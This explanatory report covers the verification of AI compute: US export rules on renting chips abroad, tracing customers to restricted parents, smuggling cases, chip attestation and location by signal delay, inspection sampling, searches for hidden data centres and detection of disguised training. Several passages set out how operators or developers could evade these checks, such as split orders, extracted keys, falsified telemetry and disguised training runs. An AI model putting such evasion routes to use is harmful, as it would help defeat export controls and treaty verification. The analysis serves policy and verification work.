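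BIS's 2023 control still applies alongside the new one. It covers data centres where a restricted company uses more than half of the compute, and BIS reads it as having no minimum number of chips. A data centre that rents 600 of its 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company would be over the older limit but below the new trigger. A data centre that rents 1,000 of its 10,000 H100s to one would be over the new trigger but well within the older limit. Tom's Hardware reports that, before the new rule, Nvidia told data centre operators to get 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies. An operator with 1,600 H100s could meet that condition, which would satisfy the older test, and still exceed the new trigger.

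### The transition and the five countries

Data centres that already provided more than the trigger amount to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not explained what happens to a data centre that applies in time but has no licence by then. Shipments already on their way when the rule appeared had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

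BIS also added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. This requirement applies whatever the chips are for. BIS will consider how well each country controls exports and how much it cooperates with American investigators.

Recipients are exempt if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports every month. According to National Law Review (2026), each report is due by the first business day of the following month. It must list the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the final destination, the product, its export classification, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. National Law Review's list does not include serial numbers, so BIS could use the reports to add up a company's purchases but not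 to identify a particular chip later found in China.

Despite the exemption, the rule on rented compute applies to American companies. If an American cloud provider in Malaysia rents 800 H100s to a Chinese developer, its supplier may need a licence because of that use, even though the destination alone doesn't require one.

### Following a customer to its parent

Suppose the operator in the running case has two linked data centres, one in Spain and one in Portugal. An Irish reseller rents 500 H100s in the first and 300 in the second, a total of 800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP. The companies are invented.

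| Company | Headquarters | Its role | How the operator finds the next company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Ireland | Signs the contract and pays the bills | The reseller's customer list, if the contract gives access to it |
| Design studio | Netherlands | Uses all 800 chips | Its shareholder records |
| Holding company | Singapore | Owns the studio | Its shareholder records |
| Parent | Shenzhen, China | Owns the holding company | Nobody owns a majority of it |

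An operator that checked only its own customer would record an Irish company with Irish owners. If it asked who used the chips, it would find a Dutch company, and one step further up, a Singaporean one. The rule applies to the rental only because of the Singaporean company. The supplier then needs a licence before sending the chips, or, if the chips are already there, the operator needs one before starting the rental.

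If the Shenzhen company sells 60% of the holding company to investors in Singapore, it may no longer be the ultimate parent, though it might keep control through a shareholders' agreement. The operator's check should still show its remaining 40% stake. National Law Review quotes BIS as wanting to prevent companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", and BIS could use that stake as a reason to look more closely.

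Or suppose the Shenzhen company owns no part of the Dutch studio but pays it to train a model. The studio's ownership records would show no restricted owner at any level, yet the rule would still apply because the studio was training the model for a restricted company. To find this out, the operator would need to see the studio's contract with its client or rely on what the studio says about the purpose of the work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing rental contracts may not entitle operators to the information they need about their customers' customers.

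### Approving the data centre in advance

Another way BIS used to control foreign data centres was to approve the operator before the chips arrived. In October 2024 it extended its Validated End-User programme to data centres. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) describes the aim as quick and reliable exports to "preapproved trusted end users". Once BIS had approved a data centre, exporters could supply it without a separate licence for each shipment.

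Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS promised a thorough review. Applicants might have to describe their customers, security measures and compliance procedures. The host country's government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe there.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 built a worldwide system around this programme. It divided countries into three groups: the closest allies, which could buy chips fairly freely; countries under arms embargoes, which could not; and most others, which faced a national cap that the White House put at the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips. BIS-approved companies could exceed the cap. An approved company from an allied country could place up to 7% of its worldwide AI compute in any one country outside the group of allies, while one from elsewhere could buy up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years. Orders totalling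 up to 26,900,000 TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence. The November 2026 trigger is less than half that amount, although it measures rented access, not purchases.

BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule removed its country groups and the data centre programme. The general Validated End-User programme remains.

Officials can learn more before an approval than a chip seller can before a sale. They can consult intelligence reports, compare applications and ask the host government for promises, and they don't lose a commission if they refuse. But an approval describes the data centre on one day, and its customers may be different a month later, so continuing reports and inspections have to follow. The November rule covers such changes by treating a new restricted use as a transfer that needs permission, but it leaves most of the checking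 to companies that want the deal to go through.

Governments could combine the two methods, as the United States already does for the United Arab Emirates. Legal 500 explains that shipments there need no licence if the recipient and all the end users are on BIS's list of approved companies. The rule on rented compute still applies to those companies, so approval does not let them serve restricted customers without limit.

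### What enforcement cases show

Smugglers have used front companies to buy AI chips. In October 2025 a Texas company called Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the US Justice Department, they used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, and the company received more than $50 million from China.

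The following month, prosecutors charged four people in Florida over the export of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Janford Realtor, which they alleged had never taken part in a property deal. If the charges are right, an estate agent in name only was ordering AI chips, which is a clear example of an order that doesn't fit the buyer's needs. In the Texas case, money from China paid for goods that were supposedly going elsewhere. A seller that compared the order, the buyer's business and the source of payment might have stopped either scheme. But these are only the schemes that investigators found, and a careful smuggler would set up a company that looked like a plausible cloud provider.

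The same problem arises when a customer orders custom chips from a factory. TSMC made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, and analysts then found a matching chip in an AI processor made by Huawei, which the United States had barred from receiving such chips. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, an agency decision that requires less proof than a criminal conviction. The November 2026 rule also tightens the checks on chip designers, and factories must now check where the designer's ultimate parent is headquartered.

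The claims about Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia chips, are weaker still. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports that Alice Huang of Megaspeed helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Johnson calls Megaspeed Chinese, but the New York Times reported in 2025 that it was based in Singapore and had started as a spin-off from a Chinese games company. Nvidia said at the time that it had investigated and found no reason to believe anyone had diverted its products. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) says the US government has reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on a restricted list. None of this is a finding that the company broke the law. Tom's Hardware also reports that B300 chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom,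 but does not explain how they got there.

The Texas and Florida cases concern chips that crossed borders, so they provide little evidence of how well KYC checks would work on rentals. A rental customer has no goods to smuggle and may not have broken any clear rule before November 2026.

### Split orders and missing ownership records

A customer can stay below the trigger by using several providers. If a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected companies, each company provides 11,082,400 TPP and none reaches the trigger, but the developer has 2,100 chips in total. Training one model across all three sites would be slow because they must keep exchanging data. The developer could avoid that delay by giving each site a separate job, such as generating training data or testing versions of a model.

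The rule on linked data centres might apply if the developer connected the three sites itself, but no provider would necessarily know about the connection. All providers could solve this by reporting large customers to one authority, which could add up each customer's usage. Egan and Heim's scheme could support this, since it already involves reports to the government. Every report would need to name the customer's ultimate parent, because a developer could otherwise rent through a different subsidiary each time. The monthly reports under the November rule include ultimate parents, but they cover shipments of hardware to the five countries and do not give a customer's total usage across providers.

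Host governments could supply some of the missing information. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. These disclosures could show that a data centre has more chips than its declared customers need, but not who any undeclared customers are.

Tracing a parent company also requires ownership records, which many places do not publish. Some countries have no public register, and others rely on what companies declare about themselves. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that gave the general public access to member states' registers of beneficial owners. The United States planned a national register for officials and banks, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting to it.

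A provider can respond by requiring the customer to prove who owns it. If the owner is a company in a jurisdiction with secret records, the customer can obtain certified shareholder documents and a signed statement from its directors. The provider can refuse to serve a customer who won't supply them. This puts the burden on the party with the easiest access to the records, but documents can be forged and a nominee can hold shares for someone else. This is another reason to look at who pays and who logs in. If the Dutch studio's invoices were paid from Shenzhen and most of its engineers connected from there, its shareholder records would matter less.

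### Cost and privacy

Cloud companies can object that the checks cost too much, especially for small providers without a compliance department. The trigger limits the most demanding checks to large rentals. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a customer renting 758 H100s would pay about $13 million a year, enough to cover a thorough investigation. But if several restricted customers' usage is added together, the provider also needs to know which of its smaller customers are restricted, so the trigger saves less work.

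Providers could share some of the cost of checking ownership. In November 2026 the US Treasury proposed letting banks get ownership information from third parties if the customer certifies that it is accurate. According to Holland & Knight, the proposal would also confirm an existing exemption from repeating the check each time a customer opens another account. Data centres could similarly accept a recent check by a specialist firm, provided they still looked for changes in ownership and usage.

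The privacy objection is stronger. A developer may have good reasons to hide its plans from competitors, and under the November rule information about a data centre's customers can pass to its chip supplier. Nvidia, for example, could learn which of a data centre's customers were expanding and which also used a rival's chips. Customers may also not want the US government to know what they are doing, particularly if their only connection with the United States is that the data centre they use bought American chips.

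An operator can confirm who owns a customer and how many chips it uses without reading its data or model. An independent auditor could examine the customer list and certify to the chip supplier that restricted companies received less than 12,000,000 TPP, giving customers' names only to BIS and only during an investigation. The supplier would have to trust the auditor. BIS would also have to accept the certificate as "sufficient information", or a supplier that relied on it would still risk the presumption of knowledge.

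## How chips are identified, located and counted

An operator can use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to learn who is using its chips, but these checks do not show that the chips are still in the building. An operator could pass every ownership check and then sell 80 of its chips to a smuggler. To rule this out, a verifier has to identify each chip, locate it, and check that the total matches the registry. The verifier also has the harder task of looking for chips that nobody declared.

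### How a chip proves which chip it is

Manufacturers print a serial number on the hardware and also store it electronically, so software can read it. Serial numbers are enough to take inventory when the operator is honest, but not to catch fraud. Anyone can copy a label, and an operator who controls the software between the chip and the inspector can change the number the inspector sees. For example, an operator could hide the sale of a chip by putting its label on a broken one of the same model.

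A secret key is harder to copy. During production, the manufacturer burns a random number into the chip by blowing microscopic fuses that nobody can restore, and the chip derives its private key from that number. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. In attestation, the chip proves its identity with a signature that the verifier checks against the certificate. Nvidia already provides its certificates for this purpose through a public web service. According to a talk abstract from CC Summit (2026), Nvidia first built this kind of attestation for the confidential computing feature of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. It is now extending attestation to whole racks of newer chips and to its fleet-monitoring software.

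Fuses keep their contents when the power is off, so a well-equipped laboratory could open a stolen chip and try to read them. A *physical unclonable function* derives the key from small accidental differences between transistors instead of storing it. In one common design, each cell in a block of memory settles at 0 or 1 when the chip starts up, and most cells settle the same way every time. The pattern across thousands of cells serves as a fingerprint from which the chip recomputes its key. Heat and age change how a few cells settle, so the chip also stores error-correction data, which should not reveal the key by itself.

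Nobody can manufacture a second chip with the same pattern, but the key is an ordinary number while the chip is using it, so a thief who extracted the key then could copy it to another device.

Both methods also depend on the manufacturer's honesty. A manufacturer could give two chips the same identity or issue certificates for chips that don't exist. China might not want to rely on certificates from an American company, so a treaty might need inspectors at the factory when the manufacturer issues the certificates.

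### Location by signal delay

A chip that can sign messages can also provide evidence of where it is. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne examined the method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), which Koopmanschap and Barten cite. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time t, the distance d to the chip satisfies

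d ≤ ct/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. The formula divides by two because the signal has to go there and back.

Suppose the reply takes 10 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum covers about 3,000 km in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light travels about a third slower in ordinary optical fibre, which would put the chip within 1,000 km. A verifier who suspects cheating should use 1,500 km, because the operator may have a faster link than fibre, such as a chain of microwave towers.

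Indirect cables, busy routers and the signing itself also delay replies. Each additional millisecond adds 150 km to the bound, so even an honest operator's chip usually appears farther away than it is. The landmark can reduce this error by sending many challenges and using the fastest reply.

A fairly loose time limit is enough to show that a chip in a data centre in Johor Bahru, just across the water from Singapore, is not in mainland China. If the chip replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in mainland China, because even Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a landmark in the city within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China, which leaves little time for signing. Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must be within the permitted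 distance of each one.

An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer. Using a decoy server in Johor Bahru to forward the challenge to a chip in Shenzhen does not shorten the delay, because the signal still has to travel to Shenzhen and back. A short delay is therefore harder to fake than an internet address or a satellite-navigation reading.

But the bound applies to whatever device holds the key. If a thief extracts the key and loads it onto a small computer in Johor Bahru, the landmark will receive prompt, valid replies while the chip works somewhere else. The bound also does not identify the building, so an operator could move a chip from a licensed data centre to an unlicensed one nearby without failing the check. A chip that never goes online sends no reply, and the verifier will notice only if the registry shows that it should have answered.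 In the running case, every chip would pass because they stay where they are and only the customer is in China.

The measurements should be cheap if the chips can already sign their responses. Renting fifty landmark servers at an assumed $500 a month each would cost $300,000 a year, roughly the price of ten H100s. Writing secure firmware, protecting the keys and investigating chips that fail to respond would probably cost much more.

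### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia announced a product called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install an open-source program on their servers, which sends data about their chips to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Customers can view their chips in "compute zones", which Nvidia describes as groups of servers at the same physical or cloud location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the software estimates location partly from network delay.

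Nvidia's monitoring software was originally optional. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, considered it unlikely to prevent smuggling because operators could decline to install it. It also cannot disable a chip. Nvidia later required it of Southeast Asian cloud providers that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software of all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

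According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will inspect customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers that refuse. TecnoAndroid reports that the company has not given a start date or explained how it will verify locations during government audits.

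This is progress, but 100,000 chips is a small part of the world's stock of millions. The software also seems least secure for the chips that smugglers are known to have bought. TecnoAndroid reports that the software supports cryptographic attestation on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but lists no such support for Hopper, which includes the H100s and H200s in the Texas smuggling case. For Hopper chips, Nvidia may have to trust data from a program running on the operator's own servers. Nvidia is also checking its own customers, and it loses sales if it finds a violation.

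### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. Bill Huizenga, a Republican representative from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga proposed adding a version of it to the House's annual defence bill.

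Under that version, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow someone to verify whether a chip has illegally gone to a country of concern, but it need not be part of the chip. The department could accept any of the following:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the site where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips.
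- Periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company or another organisation the department considers reliable. A US company would also have to certify that it keeps secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal.
- Location checks by signal delay from a trusted landmark server.
- Any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips.

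The company statements, which the bill calls "attestations", need not involve cryptography and are only as reliable as the company's own stock-taking. The department could set stricter requirements for riskier countries or buyers. For example, it might accept a statement from an American cloud company in Norway but demand signal checks from an unfamiliar company in Malaysia.

Huizenga's text also states that it does not direct the department to require kill switches, devices that stop a chip outside a permitted area, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. Signal checks would therefore have to work with the keys and firmware that chips already have. Chips inside the United States are exempt, and those already abroad are covered only if someone re-exports or transfers them. The department may also waive requirements if it finds, among other conditions, that they unduly burden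 American competitiveness, but it must give Congress 30 days' notice first.

The deadlines have become longer since 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post whose author disclaims any legal expertise, compared the original bill with the committee's March 2026 version. The June text keeps the later deadlines:

| Step | May 2025 bill | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
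| Requiring mechanisms for exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Rules on reporting diversion or tampering to BIS | Within 180 days | Optional, in a final rule due within one year |
| Assessing stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years, then annually for three years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if the department finds them appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

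If Trump signed the bill at the end of December 2026, exporters might not have to comply until the end of 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. The June text also weakens a reporting requirement, a change Rehman does not discuss. The March text said the final rule must require companies to report chips whose location they could not confirm, but the June text says only that it "may" do so. Without such reports, BIS might not learn that a chip had stopped responding.

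Rehman also objects that the department is allowed, but not required, to keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it. Such a record would help enforce the export rules now, and verifiers could use it later if governments agreed on a treaty.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it in writing (summarised in Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

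Foster's recollection is weak evidence by itself, since he supports the bill and nobody else has confirmed what was said. But Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable. Both sides may have been right about different things. Nvidia can probably report the location of chips whose owners cooperate, but nobody has shown that its software would withstand a smuggler with full control of the servers. The industry's objection also matters less to the bill as a whole, because audits and company statements need no new technology.

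In early December, Eastland's sources said the negotiators had approved the Chip Security Act for the final defence package with minimal changes, along with the AI Overwatch Act and a bill on chip-making equipment. The sources expected the package to come out within days. It was not yet law, and its final wording could differ from the June text. Senator Elizabeth Warren described the aim as having every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The June text would require less, since an annual inventory could satisfy it.

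### Inspecting a data centre

An inspection starts from the operator's declaration, which lists each chip by serial number, server and rack. The inspectors pick chips from the list at random, find them, and use their own equipment to have each one sign a random number. They should also pick servers on the floor and look them up in the list, because checking only listed chips might reveal that one is missing but would not reveal undeclared ones.

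Suppose an operator declares N chips, and D of them are missing or are not what the operator declared. The chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of these is

P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the sample is a small part of the total, P is close to 1 − (1 − D/N)ⁿ. The table gives the results for a data centre that declares 8,000 chips in 1,000 servers of eight.

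| Chips missing | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | 10% | 26% | 66% |
| 80 (ten servers) | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 400 (fifty servers) | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A sample of 300 would probably catch the operator who sold 80 chips but miss one who sold eight. To have a 95% chance of detecting a single missing eight-chip server, inspectors would need to check about 2,500 chips. That may not be worth the trouble, because eight H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed would take five years to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, while 80 would take six months. A smuggler could instead take one server from each of 100 data centres, but if inspectors checked 300 chips in each, they would almost certainly discover that at least one server was missing.

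How the inspectors choose the sample matters as much as its size. If they choose 300 chips individually, they have a 95% chance of detecting ten missing servers. Opening 38 servers and checking all eight chips in each might save time, but the chance of detection would be only 32%, even though they would check 304 chips. Smugglers usually take whole servers, so once the inspectors have found one chip in a server, checking the other seven adds very little.

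To check whether a rack has been opened between visits, inspectors can put a seal with a pattern that cannot be copied on its door and photograph it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they may not need to recount the rack. A broken seal could mean theft or a repair, and technicians in a large data centre make repairs all the time, so seals work best on hardware that is switched off or in storage. A camera can show who opened the rack, as long as the operator cannot alter the recording.

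Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, and five include tamper-proof cameras. Ansari argues that governance hardware should be designed to reveal tampering, as IAEA equipment is, rather than make it impossible. This is a more realistic standard for seals and cameras, but it only works if somebody investigates broken seals.

Visits also have to be unpredictable. Rehman notes that the Chip Security Act requires only "periodic" audits, which an operator could prepare for. Suppose an operator lends out all its chips for 90 days each year. Visits on dates the operator knows in advance will never catch this. Two visits a year on random days have a 43% chance of catching it, and four have a 68% chance. The notice period must also be short, because ten servers fit in a van and could be returned before the inspectors arrive.

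American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, which the research nonprofit C4ADS linked to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its chips. A full count would be stronger evidence than any sample, but how strong depends on whether the inspectors compared serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records and whether Megaspeed knew when they were coming. Nvidia also has an interest in the result, so a count by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would be more convincing.

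### Searching for undeclared sites

None of these checks will find a data centre that nobody declared, because its chips don't respond to landmark servers and inspectors have no address to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten examine three ways to search for hidden capacity: looking for the buildings, looking for their electricity use, and gathering information from people and documents.

A government can use satellites to look for data centres without the other side's permission. Data centres are identifiable in the images mainly by their cooling equipment. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs a row of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building would stand out.

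Smaller data centres look more ordinary. One with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft could take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures would show the same equipment, and the suspected country can close its airspace.

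Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, but this figure rests on one classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed four smaller ones, of between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish where detection fails, and an intelligence agency may do better than a published classifier. The result also does not show how many ordinary buildings a worldwide search would flag by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000, a search of a million such buildings would produce about 1,000 false leads.

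Electricity records also become harder to use as data centres get smaller. A data centre's load is high and steady, whereas most commercial buildings use less power at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough to investigate one by one, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At the smaller size, they are also hard to tell apart from the millions of ordinary businesses with similar loads. According to Ansari, BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day during training, which averages only 150 kW. Investigators also need the utility's help, and an operator that generates its own electricity may not appear in the utility's records.

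An employee or supplier could expose a hidden data centre that looks ordinary from outside, much as an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. Building permits and sales records can also provide leads. But small sites employ fewer people, buy less equipment and attract less attention, so fewer people could report them.

All these estimates assume that the owner is not trying to hide the chips. An owner who wanted to hide them could put them inside a factory that already has cooling towers and a large power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

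They expect that as facilities shrink, the search for hidden sites will fail before the other parts of a verification regime. Inspectors can monitor a declared chip however small its data centre is, because they already know it exists. They can also track new chips, because only a few companies can make them, and a secret factory for advanced chips would be much larger than the data centres it supplied. If this tracking works, inspectors mainly have to search for hidden sites when a country joins the agreement, because no new chips can reach those sites afterwards.

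How serious this weakness is depends on the compute limit. The table uses H100s at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed.

| H100s at the site | Power | Can satellites find it if the owner is not hiding it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 3.5 hours | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly | 35 hours | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Doubtful | 15 days | 40 years |
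| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 5 months | 400 years |

Miotti and Aguirre propose a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. To exceed it, a violator would need either a site large enough that satellites would have a good chance of finding it or several smaller sites working together. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a site that satellites would probably miss could complete a forbidden training run in about two weeks. If governments lower the limit further as algorithms improve, more of the sites that could violate it will be too small to find.

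## How training runs and model capabilities are checked

A verifier has to check a developer's claims about its training runs and, if the agreement limits capabilities, what the finished model can do. Counting the chips in a data centre is not enough, because the operator can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to train a model that exceeds the limit. Researchers have built laboratory prototypes of some checks, while others exist only as designs.

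### Recognising training from power and network data

Training and *inference*, the use of a finished model to answer requests, put different loads on a chip. In each training step, the chips run a batch of data through the model, calculate how each parameter contributed to the errors, and adjust the parameters. The second stage, called the backward pass, takes about twice as much calculation as the first, and inference does not need it. In a large run, thousands of chips also pause after each step to combine their results, so the whole data centre's power draw rises and falls about once a second. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the strain data centres put on power networks, adds that training keeps chips near full power for days or months, whereas the power used for inference varies unpredictably with demand.

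*Workload classification* uses these differences to guess what a chip is doing without reading the customer's data. Writers on AI governance often cite an accuracy of 95%. Ansari says classifiers can identify AI training with this accuracy when the cloud company cooperates, and names the MIT Supercloud Dataset as an example of the data they use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) attributes the figure to a 2022 study by Weiss and colleagues and warns that it may not hold for frontier models in commercial data centres.

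The dataset makes the 95% figure less impressive. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes its labelled part, which contains 3,430 jobs run on Nvidia V100 chips, a 2017 generation. All the jobs were AI training. The task was to identify which of 26 kinds of neural network each job was training, and one of the paper's own classifiers got 93% right. If the 95% comes from the same jobs, as Ansari's account suggests, it measures how well software can tell one kind of training from another. It would not show how often the software mistakes a climate simulation for training, or whether it could catch someone hiding a run.

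Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used a classifier to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. In each of five rounds, they disguised training in new ways and then improved the classifier to catch it.

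A suspect operator could falsify readings from its own chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore clamped a sensor around a chip's power cables and measured the current directly. The most recognisable moment in training was the parameter update, when the chip draws less power.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses the same kind of sensor. The verifier first records the operator's declared work, and the software then flags anything that departs from that recording. Because this method does not rely on teaching the software what training looks like, the verifier does not have to anticipate every way of disguising it.

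Putting a sensor on every chip would be expensive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, instead looked for the once-a-second rhythm of training in an entire data centre's power draw, which a simple meter on the incoming supply could measure. They had no measurements from a real data centre and used simulated data.

| Study | What it measures | Tested on | Overall result | Hardest disguise |
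|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings, once a second | Nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | Detected 43–87% of the time |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | One H200 | 97% accuracy | Detected 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Current into one chip, compared with a recording of declared work | One H200 | At least 99.9% of training detected | At least 99.9% detected |
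| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole data centre | Simulated data | At least 96% of undisguised training detected | 27% of five-minute periods flagged, but 87% of runs caught within a day |

The results are not directly comparable because the studies used different disguises and counted successes differently. None covers a real training run on thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight chips, and Kimpson's test model had 168 million parameters, several hundred times fewer than a 100-billion-parameter model.

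False alarms also matter more in a large data centre. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of work that was not training. If it checked 10,000 chips that were all running inference, it would flag about 300. Repeated checks would clear many of these, but a chip running an unusual, legitimate job might be flagged every time. The data-centre meter has a similar weakness because it detects a regular rhythm, and any other job with the same rhythm can set it off.

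How much a verifier can learn depends on who cooperates. In the running example, the data centre's operator could classify the Chinese developer's work from the chips' own readings. The developer could disguise its training, but as a tenant it could not change what the operator's monitoring software reports. If the operator were the suspect, it could send the verifier readings copied from a day of permitted work. An outside sensor prevents this, but installing and guarding it requires access to the building.

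Kimpson's method needs even more cooperation because the verifier must first record the operator's declared work. If the recording omits a permitted job, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so the verifier notices the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can classify training as normal and then miss later training without any sign of a problem. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores timing and memory signals that a verifier could use without trusting the chip or the computer around it.

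A disguise that works may still slow training or increase the compute it needs. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. The strongest one that Kimpson and colleagues found did not slow the chips, but in small experiments the developer needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. At that rate, a violator with a fixed number of hidden chips would take almost twice as long to train the model. It is unclear whether the effects would be similar for a frontier model. Operators may also install equipment that smooths a data centre's power draw for the sake of the grid, and this could hide the rhythm of training from a meter outside the building.

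Scher and Thiergart consider it especially promising to restrict network traffic instead of interpreting it. A verifier could let chips communicate quickly within groups of, say, 128, but give each group only a slow connection to the outside. That connection could still carry a model's text answers. But two groups training a 100-billion-parameter model together in the usual way would have to exchange about 200 gigabytes after every step, which takes 27 minutes at one gigabit per second. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take five years. Researchers are developing training methods that exchange data less often, so the permitted speed would need regular review.

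### Metering and guarantee processors

A meter built into each chip could count operations to show how much compute has been used, which can't be determined just by recognising that the chips are training. Ansari describes several designs, the cheapest of which would use the H100's existing counters for operations, memory use and data traffic. Nvidia built these counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, so they would do little to stop a determined operator from changing the count.

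James Petrie instead proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each would hold a usage allowance, a form of operating licence, that shrinks as the chip works, and would stop an essential part of the chip when the allowance ran out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks, but no single enclosure would surround them, so all of them would be physically exposed.

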